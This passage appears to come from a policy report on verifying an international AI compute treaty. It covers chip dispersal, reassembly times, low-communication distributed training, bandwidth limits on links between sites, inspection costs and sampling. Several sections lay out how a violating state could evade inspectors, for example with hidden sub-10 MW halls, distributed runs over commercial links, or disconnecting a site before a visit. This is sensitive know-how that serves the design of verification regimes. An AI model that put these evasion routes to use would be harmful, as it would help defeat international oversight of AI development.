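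With 32 sites of about 3,200 chips each and no empty hall to move them into, the violator would do best to train at a single site for a year, since reuniting the chips would take 592 days. If it had an empty hall, it would reunite the chips and finish the training run in 48 days. The cap would then give other governments a margin of seven weeks instead of the year they designed it to provide.

### When the hall already exists

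The main objection to dispersal as a defense against open breach is that a country can prepare a site for the chips in advance. A limit on chips does not stop it from lawfully building a large hall with power and cooling years before it breaks the agreement. If the government spends two years on construction, its breakout time is strictly long, but if other governments cannot tell what the hall is for, their warning begins only when the chips start moving.

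Many halls of this kind exist for innocent reasons. Developers usually take delivery of the chips at the end of construction, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, so a new AI data center can stand nearly complete for a while with no chips in it. A working data center can also be cleared for the purpose. Oladimeji (2025), in *Meta Deploys Nvidia Clusters Across Five Data Centers*, reports that Meta emptied five neighboring data centers that were serving live traffic, moving thousands of racks, to make room for a cluster of 129,000 H100s. Meta's vice president of engineering for infrastructure called this extremely expensive, but a government that had decided to break a treaty to get a powerful model would probably pay.

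The objection is correct but incomplete. The table shows that if a hall is ready, dispersal delays a run of 10^26 FLOP by about five weeks compared with a hub. To get the delays of six months or more in the other two columns, the parties would have to monitor large powered halls as well as chips.

Data halls are easier to watch than chips in some respects. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that identify AI data centers in satellite images: cooling units on the roof or around the building, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. These are all in place before the chips arrive, and a violator cannot move them overnight. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably find facilities above 10 MW, enough to power about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones.

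Suppose inspectors find every hall above 10 MW and the violator has a hidden one just below that size. Training on 10,000 chips would then take 116 days. With the low-column times for collection, installation and testing, the total is roughly 152 days, or five months, compared with 48 days if the large hall had escaped notice. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the parties would have to lower the power limit as hardware improves. A 10 MW hall full of the GB300 racks described earlier would hold about 13,000 H100-equivalents and finish training in about three months.

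Satellite images would not be enough to find a reassembled cluster. Amazon's standard cloud data center has no obvious cooling fans outside and can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks draw more power. It estimates that its database covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 78%, and says that many sites below 100 MW could be missing. Governments with their own satellites and a treaty requiring owners to declare their data centers would miss less than a research group working mostly from public sources. But an image of a roof does not show whether the racks underneath are used for AI, ordinary cloud services or nothing at all, so someone has to go inside to check.

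A workable rule might require owners to register any site above a certain power capacity, whether or not it has AI chips, and to admit inspectors. The threshold would have to apply to a whole campus, because Meta's five buildings make up one cluster. It would also have to apply to permitted sites, because a site with 1,000 chips and a 100 MW power supply would comply with a cap on chips per site while providing the hall a violator needs for a large cluster. Each permitted site should therefore have little more power and cooling than its chips require. The parties could also store the network switches for a large cluster apart from the chips.

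In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues define "AI hardware" to include networking equipment, power supplies and cooling equipment. But their definition of a covered cluster counts only chips, so a hall without chips is not a covered cluster, however large it is.

Registration would be cheap if inspectors worked while construction continued, and expensive if they delayed it. In the financial model of Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a three-month delay costs the owner of a 100 MW data center in the United States about $178 million. Companies would resist a slow approval process, though most would have no intention of hosting a prohibited run.

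None of this helps much if the limit is 10^24 FLOP. About 390 H100s could complete a run that size in 30 days, and they need only about 0.5 MW before cooling. Inspectors couldn't watch every ordinary building with that much power, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search to become intractable as facilities shrink. At that limit, inspectors would have to track the chips themselves, a few dozen at a time.

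## Can scattered chips train a large model without being reunited?

The reassembly times above apply if a violator has to bring the chips together. If the chips can train one model without being moved, the violator needs no trucks, empty hall or installation crews. Developers have trained a 72-billion-parameter model over internet connections between separate sites. No public run of this kind has come near 10^26 FLOP, so estimates at that scale are extrapolations, but they suggest that a treaty can't rely on distance alone.

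### Why ordinary training needs fast links

Training proceeds in steps. At each step, the chips process a batch of text and calculate how to change each of the model's settings, or parameters, so that its output fits the text better. These changes are called gradients. When several groups of chips share the work, each group has its own copy of the model and processes part of the batch. The groups then average their gradients and update every copy in the same way before the next step.

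This exchange involves a lot of data because every parameter has its own gradient. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) gives the example of a model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-R1. Each group of chips has to send about 1.3 terabytes per step and receive the same amount, which comes to roughly 260 gigabytes per second if a step lasts ten seconds. Jaime Sevilla calculates in Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) that training a model of this size in the ordinary way would take about 5,000 years if each site uploaded at 60 megabits per second (Mbit/s), a typical home speed.

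Distance is a much smaller obstacle than bandwidth. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 4,800 km fiber network joining 23 sites in the eastern United States, each with at least 300 MW of power. A signal would take about 24 milliseconds to travel its length. Dedicated fiber would carry 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers, and would lengthen a 100-day run by at most five days. This is only a design, but Nvidia has tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model split between two data centers 1,000 km apart.

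Permitted sites with links like these are one cluster for the purposes of a treaty, however far apart they are. Inspectors would have a fair chance of noticing someone laying the fibre. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) describes a second kind of distributed training, in which communities train models over the internet. These groups can't lay their own fibre, so they have had to find ways to train with less data passing between machines.

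### Training with rare exchanges

The best-known method is DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. A round of training has five steps:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and takes its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains alone for a set number of steps, often dozens or hundreds.
3. It subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference is its update.
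4. It sends the update, usually in compressed form.
5. The sites average all the updates, apply the average to the starting copy, and begin the next round from the result.

In its simplest form, the last step is:

new copy = old copy − α × average of (old copy − each site's copy)

If α is 1, the new copy is the average of the sites' copies. Douillard and colleagues got much better models by adding momentum, which carries part of the change from earlier rounds into the next.

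The method loses some efficiency because the copies diverge while the sites train separately, and averaging several different improvements is usually worse than making one coordinated improvement. In the original experiments, sites could go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality.

Compression reduces the traffic further. In the largest public run of this kind, described in *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), each site sent only the 64 largest values in every block of 4,096, with two bits of precision for each. Each site stored what it had left out and added most of it to its next update, so most of that information still arrived, only later.

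Early versions had to wait for the slowest site. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) removed that wait by using a central server that averages whatever updates have arrived and lets late sites catch up. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing about once a year, training in eight independent groups kept 88% of the chips' time productive, compared with 58% for ordinary training that automatically works around failed chips. In another test, a single run using two generations of Google's chips matched the quality of a run that waited for every group.

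Both results matter for a treaty because closing one site would slow such a run without stopping it, and a violator could use the older chips in its permitted stock alongside the newer ones.

### How much bandwidth a run needs

The average bandwidth a site needs for sending updates is:

bandwidth = update size / time between exchanges

The update size is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by the compression factor. The time between exchanges is the number of steps each site takes alone times the time per step.

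Covenant-72B has about 72.7 billion parameters. At 32 bits each, an uncompressed update is 291 gigabytes. Each site trained for 20 minutes between exchanges, taking 30 steps at 40 seconds per step. Compression made the updates 146 times smaller. The table shows what each saving contributes.

| Method | Size of update | Time between exchanges | Bandwidth for sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step | 291 GB | 40 seconds | 58 Gbit/s |
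| Exchange every 30 steps | 291 GB | 20 minutes | 1.9 Gbit/s |
| Exchange every 30 steps, compressed | 2 GB | 20 minutes | 13 Mbit/s |

Together, the two savings cut the upload bandwidth needed by a factor of more than 4,000, to less than a quarter of a typical home upload speed. Downloading takes more bandwidth because each site in this run received the updates of all the others. With 20 sites, that is about 38 GB per round, or 250 Mbit/s on average. A model with ten times as many parameters would need ten times the bandwidth if the timing and compression stayed the same.

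These averages assume that sites communicate while they train. The Covenant sites stopped training to exchange updates, so they needed faster links for a short time. Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took 70 seconds on connections with download speeds of 500 Mb/s and upload speeds of 110 Mb/s. But uploading 2 GB at 110 Mb/s would take about 145 seconds. The figures fit only if the speeds are in megabytes per second, which would make the connections eight times as fast as stated. They would still be ordinary commercial links, far slower than the network inside an AI cluster.

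### What developers have trained so far

The table lists the main public results up to late 2026.

| Run | Parameters | Sites | Links between sites | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 | Internet | Chips spent 82% of the time training |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Up to 20 | Internet | Chips spent 94.5% of the time training |
| Decoupled DiLoCo tests | Up to 9 billion | 8 groups of chips | About 100 times less traffic than ordinary training | Test scores matched ordinary training |
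| Google DeepMind's four-region run | 12 billion | 4 US regions | 2 to 5 Gbit/s | Completed over links that existing data centers could have |

The share of time spent training doesn't reflect the quality lost through rare exchanges, so test scores are a better guide. Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster on nearly twice as much text. Covenant-72B scored lower on five of the seven tests in that comparison. The two models had different training data, so the scores can't show how much of the gap came from splitting the work.

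Other attempts have gone worse. Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model that Nous Research trained over the internet, scored below the much smaller INTELLECT-1 on all seven tests. In a controlled comparison, Douillard and colleagues trained the same models with distributed and conventional methods and found equal scores, but their largest model was small by current standards.

The result most relevant to dispersal comes from Google DeepMind (2026), because its four regions are more like a few permitted sites than a volunteer network is. An ordinary data center can get links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

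None of these runs was large enough to produce a leading model. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, puts Covenant-72B at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about half of MIRI's ceiling of 10^24 and one two-hundredth of the 10^26 FLOP in the earlier examples. So there is already strong evidence that scattered chips could approach a very low treaty limit. Whether they could approach a high one depends on how efficiency changes with scale.

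### How much efficiency is lost at larger scale

At the end of 2025, Sevilla found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train leading models. The computation used in internet runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, against fivefold for leading models, and at those rates internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI concluded that training a leading model over the internet is technically feasible, but that independent developers probably won't gather enough chips to do it this decade.

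That last point is much less reassuring under a treaty. A government with 100,000 permitted chips already has what the independent developers lack, so its problem is the efficiency it loses by splitting the run.

Sevilla estimates this loss from published experiments. Going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. If each further eightfold increase in the number of sites has the same effect, then 10,000 sites would need about six times the computation of a single cluster. The table applies this rule to the earlier example of 100,000 H100-equivalents and a run of 10^26 FLOP.

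| Sites | Chips per site | Computation compared with one cluster | Length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1 | 12 days |
| 10 | 10,000 | 1.6 times | 18 days |
| 100 | 1,000 | 2.5 times | 28 days |
| 1,000 | 100 | 3.8 times | 45 days |

With 100 sites, the run takes 28 days plus the time the violator needs to connect the sites and set up the software. Reuniting the same chips and then training would take 48 days in the fastest estimate above, which assumes an empty hall is ready, and 183 days in the middle estimate. So a violator with adequate links would probably leave the chips where they are, and watching for empty halls would not stop the run.

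Sevilla's rule comes from tests with at most eight sites, and he calls extending it to 10,000 naive. The estimate may be too pessimistic for a very large model, because the loss from averaging many copies tends to shrink as models grow, but it may also overestimate a government's ability to make a hundred sites work together on the first attempt. Even if the penalty for splitting the run were five times what the table assumes, 100 sites would finish in about 142 days, still less than the middle estimate for reuniting the chips.

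### MIRI's simulation and the new definition of a cluster

Rahman, who works at MIRI, studied what a developer could train in secret within about two years if every site stayed under the draft treaty's registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents and the sites communicated at 100 Mbit/s. This is a harder case than a government with permitted sites of 1,000 chips. His simulator reduces the computation a run would perform by several efficiency factors, which he estimated from published experiments.

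Most of the lost efficiency comes from averaging many copies of the model that have learned from different data. In the simulated runs, averaging leaves between 15% and 90% of the computation effective. Long gaps between exchanges reduce efficiency by another 2 to 10%, and compression by about 1%. Latency has almost no effect, because sending an update takes far longer than the signal's travel time.

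For a run of 10^25 FLOP, scattered hardware costs about three times as much as a single cluster, and the cost rises more than 100-fold between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. A very small site also lacks the memory for a large model, so the developer has to train a smaller one with far more compute than is efficient for its size. In Rahman's simulation, a run that nominally reaches 10^26 FLOP produces a model about as good as one from a well-planned run with a fifth of the compute.

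Rahman mainly concludes that distributed training can pass every existing or proposed compute limit from sites below every proposed monitoring threshold. The evidence is much stronger for the lower limits. He fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with no more than 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. He also assumed that the developer had enough good training data and that every site finished its work on time. He considers the general finding robust but the exact numbers very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP.

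The results led MIRI to revise its definition of a cluster, described earlier. MIRI had set the limit on links between separate machines at 25 Gbit/s because that is slower than the connections in AI clusters but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center.

The bandwidth table shows why the 25 Gbit/s threshold no longer separates training from other uses. Exchanging updates at every step for a 72-billion-parameter model takes 58 Gbit/s, but exchanging them every 30 steps takes only 1.9 Gbit/s. The links in Google DeepMind's run were also below the threshold. A run over slower links is still illegal, because the definition also covers chips that someone has networked to work on one job. But an inspector who finds one small group of chips may be unable to prove that it belongs to a larger network.

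A site's fast memory determines how large a model it can hold. Some chips have a lot of it for their speed, so a site could stay under the old limit on computing power and still hold a large model. MIRI's remedy is a limit of 1,280 GB of fast memory per cluster, the amount in 16 H100s. An ordinary eight-chip H100 server has 640 GB and would remain exempt.

MIRI says the change forces a secret developer to use five times as many sites and nearly doubles the cost. Rahman's paper, published a month later, also estimates about five times as many sites, but a cost increase of roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. A well-funded government could pay either amount. The extra sites probably matter more, because each one needs equipment and technicians and gives someone another chance to notice or report it.

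The memory limit helps against undeclared chips but does little about a country's permitted sites, which are already on the register and may lawfully hold far more than 1,280 GB. To stop those sites from working together, inspectors need some control over the connections between them.

### Limiting the links between groups of chips

Rahman doubts that bandwidth limits can catch hidden sites. There are too many broadband customers to audit, and most internet traffic is encrypted, so an observer sees only how much data goes where. But at a declared site, inspectors can find every cable that enters the building and put a device on it.

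The idea depends on training a model requiring far more data transfer than inference, which means running the model for customers. Copies of a model that answer different customers don't need to exchange data. For the 671-billion-parameter model above, Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of 72 chips needs about 1.4 megabytes per second for its inputs and outputs, whereas training needs roughly 100,000 times more.

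Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and only enough bandwidth out of it for text. They think this would likely need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to the owner's code. But a group can still train a model on its own. At the speed assumed here, 128 H100s would take about 25 years to reach 10^26 FLOP but only 90 days to reach 10^24. Each group therefore has to be smaller than the largest site that is safe under the treaty's limit, just as a separate building would have to be.

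Sarbakysh and Moskvin tried such a limit on real hardware. They rented two machines with two Nvidia A100 chips each, connected by a 100 Gbit/s link, and recorded the traffic between them. They then ran several kinds of work:

| Work | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of two language models | 2 to 3 GB per second |
| DiLoCo training, one exchange every 500 steps | Nothing for long periods, then bursts of 0.15 to 0.2 GB per second |
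| Answering text requests | About 10 kB per second |
| Generating images | Up to about 700 kB per second |

The proposed limit for this setup is 1 megabyte per second. All inference work stayed below it once the models had loaded, although image generation came close. DiLoCo cut total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its bursts were still more than 100 times the limit and easy to detect. The limit makes ordinary training impractical, since a single 291 GB exchange for a model the size of Covenant-72B would take more than three days.

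This is encouraging evidence, but the test used only four chips and a DiLoCo run with 8 billion parameters, while commercial inference often spreads one model over dozens of chips. The monitoring software also ran on the machines it was monitoring, so a dishonest owner could have falsified the readings. Loading a model exceeds the limit too, so a real system would need an exception for it, perhaps with inspectors checking each model first. Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that better distributed training could eventually fit under the limit, so the parties would need a way to lower it without renegotiating the treaty. Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through scored practice on tasks, needs less communication than pre-training, the initial training on a large body of data.

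### What a dispersal rule has to add

A rule that only caps the chips at each site and sets a minimum distance between sites does not cover the data connections between them, which now matter at least as much. The parties would need to treat any permitted sites that can exchange data above an agreed rate as one site and apply the cap to their combined chips. Otherwise a country could comply with a cap of 1,000 chips per site and still use 100,000 for one training run.

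To apply such a rule, inspectors would need a register of every data line into each site, including private fibre. They would also need to monitor those lines with a device the owner does not control, rather than rely on the owner's software. The device should record where traffic goes as well as how much there is. Permitted sites need outside connections to serve their customers, but few have a reason to send one another large amounts of data every day.

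These measures work best against a secret run. A government that breaks the treaty openly can expel the inspectors and remove their devices, and reconnecting a site is much quicker than moving a thousand chips. The parties could slow reconnection by allowing each site only as much cable and network equipment as its permitted work needs. But they can't remove every connection, and low-communication training needs so little bandwidth that an ordinary commercial line may be enough.

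For a limit of 10^26 FLOP, spreading the chips across 100 sites could therefore delay an open breach by only about 16 days compared with a single hub, plus the time needed to connect the sites. The earlier estimates of six months or more apply only if the violator can't make distributed training work at that scale. Negotiators should not count on the violator failing, given how quickly the public runs have grown.

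## How does the cost of inspection grow with the number of sites?

Limits on chips, power and data links work only if inspectors check them at every permitted site. Much of that work is the same at a site with 100 chips as at one with 10,000, so inspection costs rise with the number of sites. They rise steeply if inspectors live at each site and slowly if inspectors visit a few sites at random. Whether random visits are enough depends mainly on the treaty's limit on training runs.

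### What inspectors do at one site

Supervision begins with the registry of serial numbers and the cameras described earlier. Scher and Thiergart think governments could introduce these measures immediately, because they require access but no new technology.

Inspectors do not have to read every serial number. If they check a random share of the stock, their chance of noticing missing chips is roughly:

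chance of detection = 1 − (1 − share checked)^(number missing)

To have a 95% chance of detecting that 100 of 100,000 chips are missing, inspectors have to check about 3,000. That number doesn't depend on how the country distributes its chips, but the amount of travel does. In a hub, all 3,000 are on one campus. With 100 sites of 1,000 chips, inspectors would have to visit every site, and with 1,000 sites of 100 chips, they would have to visit about 950.

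A count holds only for the day of the visit, so other controls have to cover the time in between. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, would have inspectors monitor four things continuously:

- who enters and leaves, and which devices they touch
- the cables of the inspectors' own monitoring equipment
- radio signals and sound from the servers, which could secretly carry data out
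- the outer perimeter

He thinks random spot checks are enough to verify the seals, the sensors and who really made each monitoring device. He proposes that each side trust only the processors it made itself. Several devices from different supply chains would therefore do the same monitoring and check each other's results, which adds to the equipment at each site.

The hardest task is finding out what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting, in which the owner keeps a register of every job and inspectors verify a sample of the entries. If the verified jobs account for nearly all the chips' available time, too little remains for a forbidden run.

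The accuracy this requires depends on the limit. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 10^15 FLOP per second, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 28 million chip-hours. That is 3.2% of what 100,000 chips can supply in a year, so inspectors would have to account for about 97% of the chips' time. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes 0.03%, which is much smaller than any plausible bookkeeping error. Splitting the chips among more sites makes the accounting easier only if the sites cannot train a model together. If they can, inspectors have to add up the unexplained time across all of them.

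Cankaya doubts that totals of this kind are enough to catch secret development. He wants evidence that identifies each individual piece of work, and proposes to collect it in three steps:

1. Network taps, devices that copy the traffic on a cable, turn each record into a short code called a hash. Nobody can work back from the hash to the data, but any change to the data would produce a different hash.
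2. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the owner keeps the records.
3. The inspectors later pick some records at random. The owner has to enter them into an isolated machine at the site, which repeats the work and discloses only what the parties have agreed on, such as whether the job complied with the rules.

Customer data and business secrets never leave the building. The design is untested as a whole, and Cankaya published it partly so that engineers and security experts would correct it.

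### Costs per site and costs per chip

The total cost of supervision has two parts:

total cost = S × f + N × c

The total cost of inspection is S × f + N × c, where S is the number of sites, f the fixed cost of supervising one site, N the number of chips and c the cost per chip. The fixed cost covers a guarded entrance, a perimeter, an isolated room for repeating jobs and travel to the site. The cost per chip covers reading serial numbers, the taps (which increase with the number of servers) and the computing power for repeating jobs. With a fixed stock of 100,000 chips, N × c is the same in every layout, so inspecting a thousand small sites costs 999 × f more than inspecting a single hub.

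Staff are likely to be the largest part of f. A year has 8,760 hours, and a full-time inspector works about 1,750 of them after holidays, training and sick leave. Staffing one post around the clock therefore takes five people.

The table applies this to the 100,000-chip stock, assuming that every site needs at least one such post and that large sites need about one more for every 5,000 chips. The single hub therefore has 20 posts for its gates, control room, loading docks and halls. The table also assumes that an inspector costs $200,000 a year, including travel, housing and support staff. The last column compares five years of this spending with the price of the chips, about $3.1 billion at the 2025 price given earlier.

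| Layout | Posts per site | Inspectors | Cost per year | Five-year cost as a share of the chips' price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 site of 100,000 chips | 20 | 100 | $20 million | 3% |
| 10 sites of 10,000 | 3 | 150 | $30 million | 5% |
| 100 sites of 1,000 | 1 | 500 | $100 million | 16% |
| 1,000 sites of 100 | 1 | 5,000 | $1 billion | 160% |

The hub has one inspector for every 1,000 chips, compared with one for every 20 at the thousand small sites. Different assumptions about pay would raise or lower all four rows together. Adding staff at the hub would narrow the gap, but even with 100 posts it would need only a tenth as many people as the thousand sites.

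The figures for small sites may be too low, because a single inspector on duty is a weak safeguard. Cankaya expects that a host government might insist on inspection teams with diverse backgrounds whose members watch each other, since it will worry about inspectors stealing secrets. The inspecting governments worry that the host will bribe or threaten someone who works alone. With two people at every post, the thousand sites would need 10,000 inspectors, whereas staff at a hub already have colleagues nearby.

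Few estimates of the cost of supervising AI sites have been published, but Cankaya offers a target. He thinks governments and companies will accept monitoring equipment only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. If the 10% also has to cover staff, only the first two of the four layouts in the table qualify.

The number of sites a country needs depends on the treaty's limit. With a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a one-year margin, 32 sites are enough. Inspecting them would take 160 inspectors and cost $32 million a year, which over five years comes to 5% of the chips' price. With a limit of 10^24 FLOP, each site could hold only 32 chips. Those chips cost about $1 million, and guarding them would cost about $1 million every year, so governments would scrap them rather than pay that much.

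### Visiting a random few

Inspectors can avoid most of this expense if they visit sites at random instead of living there. The formula for counting chips also works for sites:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − visits / S)^k

Here k is the number of sites that have to cheat together. The table shows the result for 1,000 sites.

| Sites that cheat together | Chance that 60 visits reach at least one | Visits needed for a 95% chance |
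|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 950 |
| 10 | 46% | 259 |
| 50 | 95% | 59 |
| 100 | 99.8% | 30 |

Sampling therefore works well against a violation that needs many sites but badly against one that needs a single site. A violator needs 32 sites of 100 chips to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in a year if the sites work as efficiently as one cluster. With the losses that Sevilla estimated for split runs, it needs about 75, and 60 visits would reach at least one of them with a probability of 99%. The inefficiency of distributed training helps inspectors by forcing the violator to use more sites.

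One site of 100 chips can finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in 116 days. If inspectors spread 60 visits over a year, about 19 would fall within the run, and the chance that any of them is to that site is 2%. Under a limit that low, inspectors have to supervise every site continuously or find another way to see what each one is doing.

These percentages also assume that an inspector who arrives during a violation recognizes it. If inspectors miss half of these violations, the chance of catching at least one of 50 cheating sites with 60 visits drops from 95% to 78%. Evidence that the owner cannot erase, such as the hashes from network taps, helps because a visit can then expose work that stopped days earlier.

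Advance notice could invalidate the calculation. A distributed run can continue without one of its sites, so a violator with a day's warning could disconnect the site due for inspection, load an ordinary customer job there and keep the run going at the other 49. Inspectors would need the right to arrive without naming the site beforehand, and a way to freeze the records of every site when they announce a visit to any of them.

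The chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on the stakes. Cankaya borrows a rule from cryptography that cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain. With a 95% chance of detection, the penalty only has to be slightly larger than the gain. With a 6% chance, it has to be about 17 times larger, and it is hard to think of a penalty that large for a government that expects a decisive military or economic advantage.

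More sites also mean more false alarms. A hash mismatch may come from cheating, a faulty device or a mistake in the checking software. If each of 1,000 sites produced one unexplained mismatch a year, inspectors would have to resolve almost three a day. Dismissing most of them as malfunctions could let a violator go unnoticed, while treating each as a breach would soon cause the agreement to collapse. Cankaya recommends that the parties test the system for typical errors beforehand and agree on steps for determining whether a mismatch comes from an error or from cheating.

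People are also more likely to reveal a secret run when it uses more sites. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programs and staff interviews to work well and note that both have strong precedents. A run across 75 sites stays secret only if the technicians at each one keep quiet or don't know what the machines are doing.

### What existing inspectorates spend

The IAEA is the inspectorate whose work most resembles supervising a dispersed layout. At the end of 2024 it had 1,388 nuclear facilities and other locations under safeguards, the checks that keep nuclear material out of weapons. Its staff carried out 3,155 verification activities that year and spent 14,777 days in the field. IAEA's *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €171.4 million to nuclear verification in 2026, 39% of the agency's operational budget.

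Combining the two sets of figures gives rough averages:

- €123,000 a year for each location
- 2.3 verification activities and almost 11 field days a year for each location
- €54,000 for each verification activity

These costs include laboratories, equipment and analysis at headquarters as well as travel and pay. The full costs are somewhat higher, because the IAEA also depends on voluntary contributions, which the regular budget doesn't include.

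At the same average, supervising 1,000 AI sites would cost about €123 million a year, less than a sixth of the cost of resident inspectors. Supervising 100 sites would cost about €12 million, less than the cost of the 100 resident inspectors at a single hub. Relying on 60 random visits a year would cost only about €3.3 million, after a first round of visits to all 1,000 sites for roughly €54 million. Inspecting many sites occasionally can therefore be cheaper than inspecting one hub constantly, but the hub's inspectors would notice a violation within hours, while visiting inspectors might need months.

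Individual locations differ widely from the averages. At the end of 2024, the IAEA had 1,359 cameras operating or ready to use, but they were at only 231 facilities, about a sixth of the total. Many of the others hold little nuclear material and need few visits. The IAEA also relies heavily on seals, which show whether anyone has opened a container. Inspectors verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

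Seals are much less useful for chips in permitted use than for uranium. Uranium in a sealed container can't be used until someone opens it, whereas a chip can work on a forbidden model without anyone touching the server. A seal on a rack shows that the hardware is still there, but inspectors need the taps or the job register to learn what the chips are running. The IAEA average is therefore probably too low for an AI site of any size.

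If a worldwide agreement placed the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips in sites of 1,000, inspectors would have 20,200 sites to cover, about 15 times as many as the IAEA has. At the IAEA's average cost per site, this would cost roughly €2.5 billion a year. Hubs of 100,000 chips would reduce the number of sites to about 200. With 100 resident inspectors at each, the hubs would need about 20,000 people, at a cost of $4 billion a year. Both sums are below 1% of the price of the chips, but either arrangement would require an inspectorate much larger than any that exists.

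Governments may be reluctant to pay for an inspection system whose cost rises with every new site, which would leave it vulnerable to budget freezes and cuts. The IAEA's member states froze its regular budget for 2026 at the 2025 level, without adjusting for inflation, and cut €51 million from the agency's two-year proposal, even as the agency reported growing demand for its services, including safeguards. Its verification activities fell from 3,155 in 2024 to nearly 3,000 in 2025, by Xinhua's count.

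The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the 1997 ban on chemical weapons, has used both constant and occasional inspection. While countries were destroying their declared stockpiles, which they finished in July 2023, its inspectors stayed at the destruction plants and monitored them around the clock. There were few such plants, and a mistake at any of them could have meant the loss of finished weapons.

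About 5,000 chemical plants are open to OPCW inspection, and before the pandemic the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year, enough for about 5% of the plants. It visits plants that handle the most dangerous chemicals much more often than the rest, and an inspection of an ordinary plant lasts no more than 24 hours. The OPCW's total budget was then about €70 million a year, so even if all of it had gone to industry inspections, they would have cost less than €300,000 each on average.

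If a single plant cheats, a 5% chance of a visit is about as weak a check as the 6% in the sampling table. Governments accept this partly because a militarily useful stockpile takes a lot of chemicals and leaves other traces. The equivalent for chips would be a high limit on training runs, so that breaking it would take many sites.

The chemical weapons treaty also required countries that owned chemical weapons to pay for verifying their storage and destruction, unless the OPCW's council decided otherwise. If a chip agreement charged owners f for each site they kept open, an owner with one site of 100 chips would pay as much as an owner with one site of 10,000. Most small owners would then move their chips into a larger facility without being ordered to. An agreement meant to encourage dispersal would instead have to pay the inspection costs of small sites from a common fund.

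### Can remote monitoring make extra sites cheap?

The staffing estimate assumes that people do most of the monitoring. Cankaya would replace them with equipment where possible, because people can leak secrets and could not review millions of jobs a day. His system uses parts that suppliers already make, and he wants owners to be able to add it to existing AI hardware within weeks or months. If instruments did nearly all the monitoring, f would fall and the number of sites would affect the cost of inspection much less.

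The cost of supervising each site would have to fall a long way to keep the total for 1,000 sites of 100 chips within 10% of the chips' price over five years. It could not exceed about $62,000 a year, which is a sixteenth of the cost of one round-the-clock post and less than half of the IAEA's average. For 100 sites of 1,000 chips, the limit would be about $620,000 a year per site, enough for good equipment and frequent visits but not for a permanent post.

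Some of the saving could come from chips that report their own location, which would remove the need to send people to count them. Scher and Thiergart think this requires better protection against tampering than current chips have.

The IAEA has used remote monitoring for years, and in 2024 it collected 1,927 data streams from unattended instruments at 167 facilities in 32 countries. Its inspectors still spent 475 more days in the field than the year before. The instruments let inspectors concentrate on other tasks, but someone has to install, repair and test them, and investigate when a signal stops. Remote methods are much weaker without any access to the site. The IAEA could not enter North Korea's Yongbyon nuclear site in 2024, so it could not confirm what was happening inside the buildings.

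Cankaya's own requirements limit the saving as well. He doesn't expect anyone to make hardware that is fully safe from tampering by a capable government soon, so he assumes cameras, sensors or vetted guards wherever the system operates. An attacker can practice in secret on a copy of the equipment and use only the methods that work. Each installation therefore needs physical protection, and the cost of that protection rises with the number of sites.

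Small sites could share the people who respond to alarms. Suppose 20 regional bases each keep a two-person team on duty day and night, and each base covers 50 of the 1,000 sites. This would take 200 inspectors instead of 5,000 and cost $40 million a year, or $40,000 per site. The 10% target would then leave about $22,000 per site for equipment and routine visits, which is tight but makes remote supervision of many sites conceivable.

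The weak point is the time a team needs to reach a site. A three-hour delay hardly matters against a training run that takes months, but it matters much more if the alarm means that somebody is loading servers into a van.

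## How easily could small lots of chips leak away from many sites?

Since October 2022 the United States has required a license to export advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers have moved large numbers there without one. No country has yet put its AI chips under international inspection, so these smuggling cases are the best evidence on how chips go missing. Most of them rest on charges that no court has decided. The chips were also goods for sale, and nobody guarded them the way inspectors would guard a declared site.

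### Five cases

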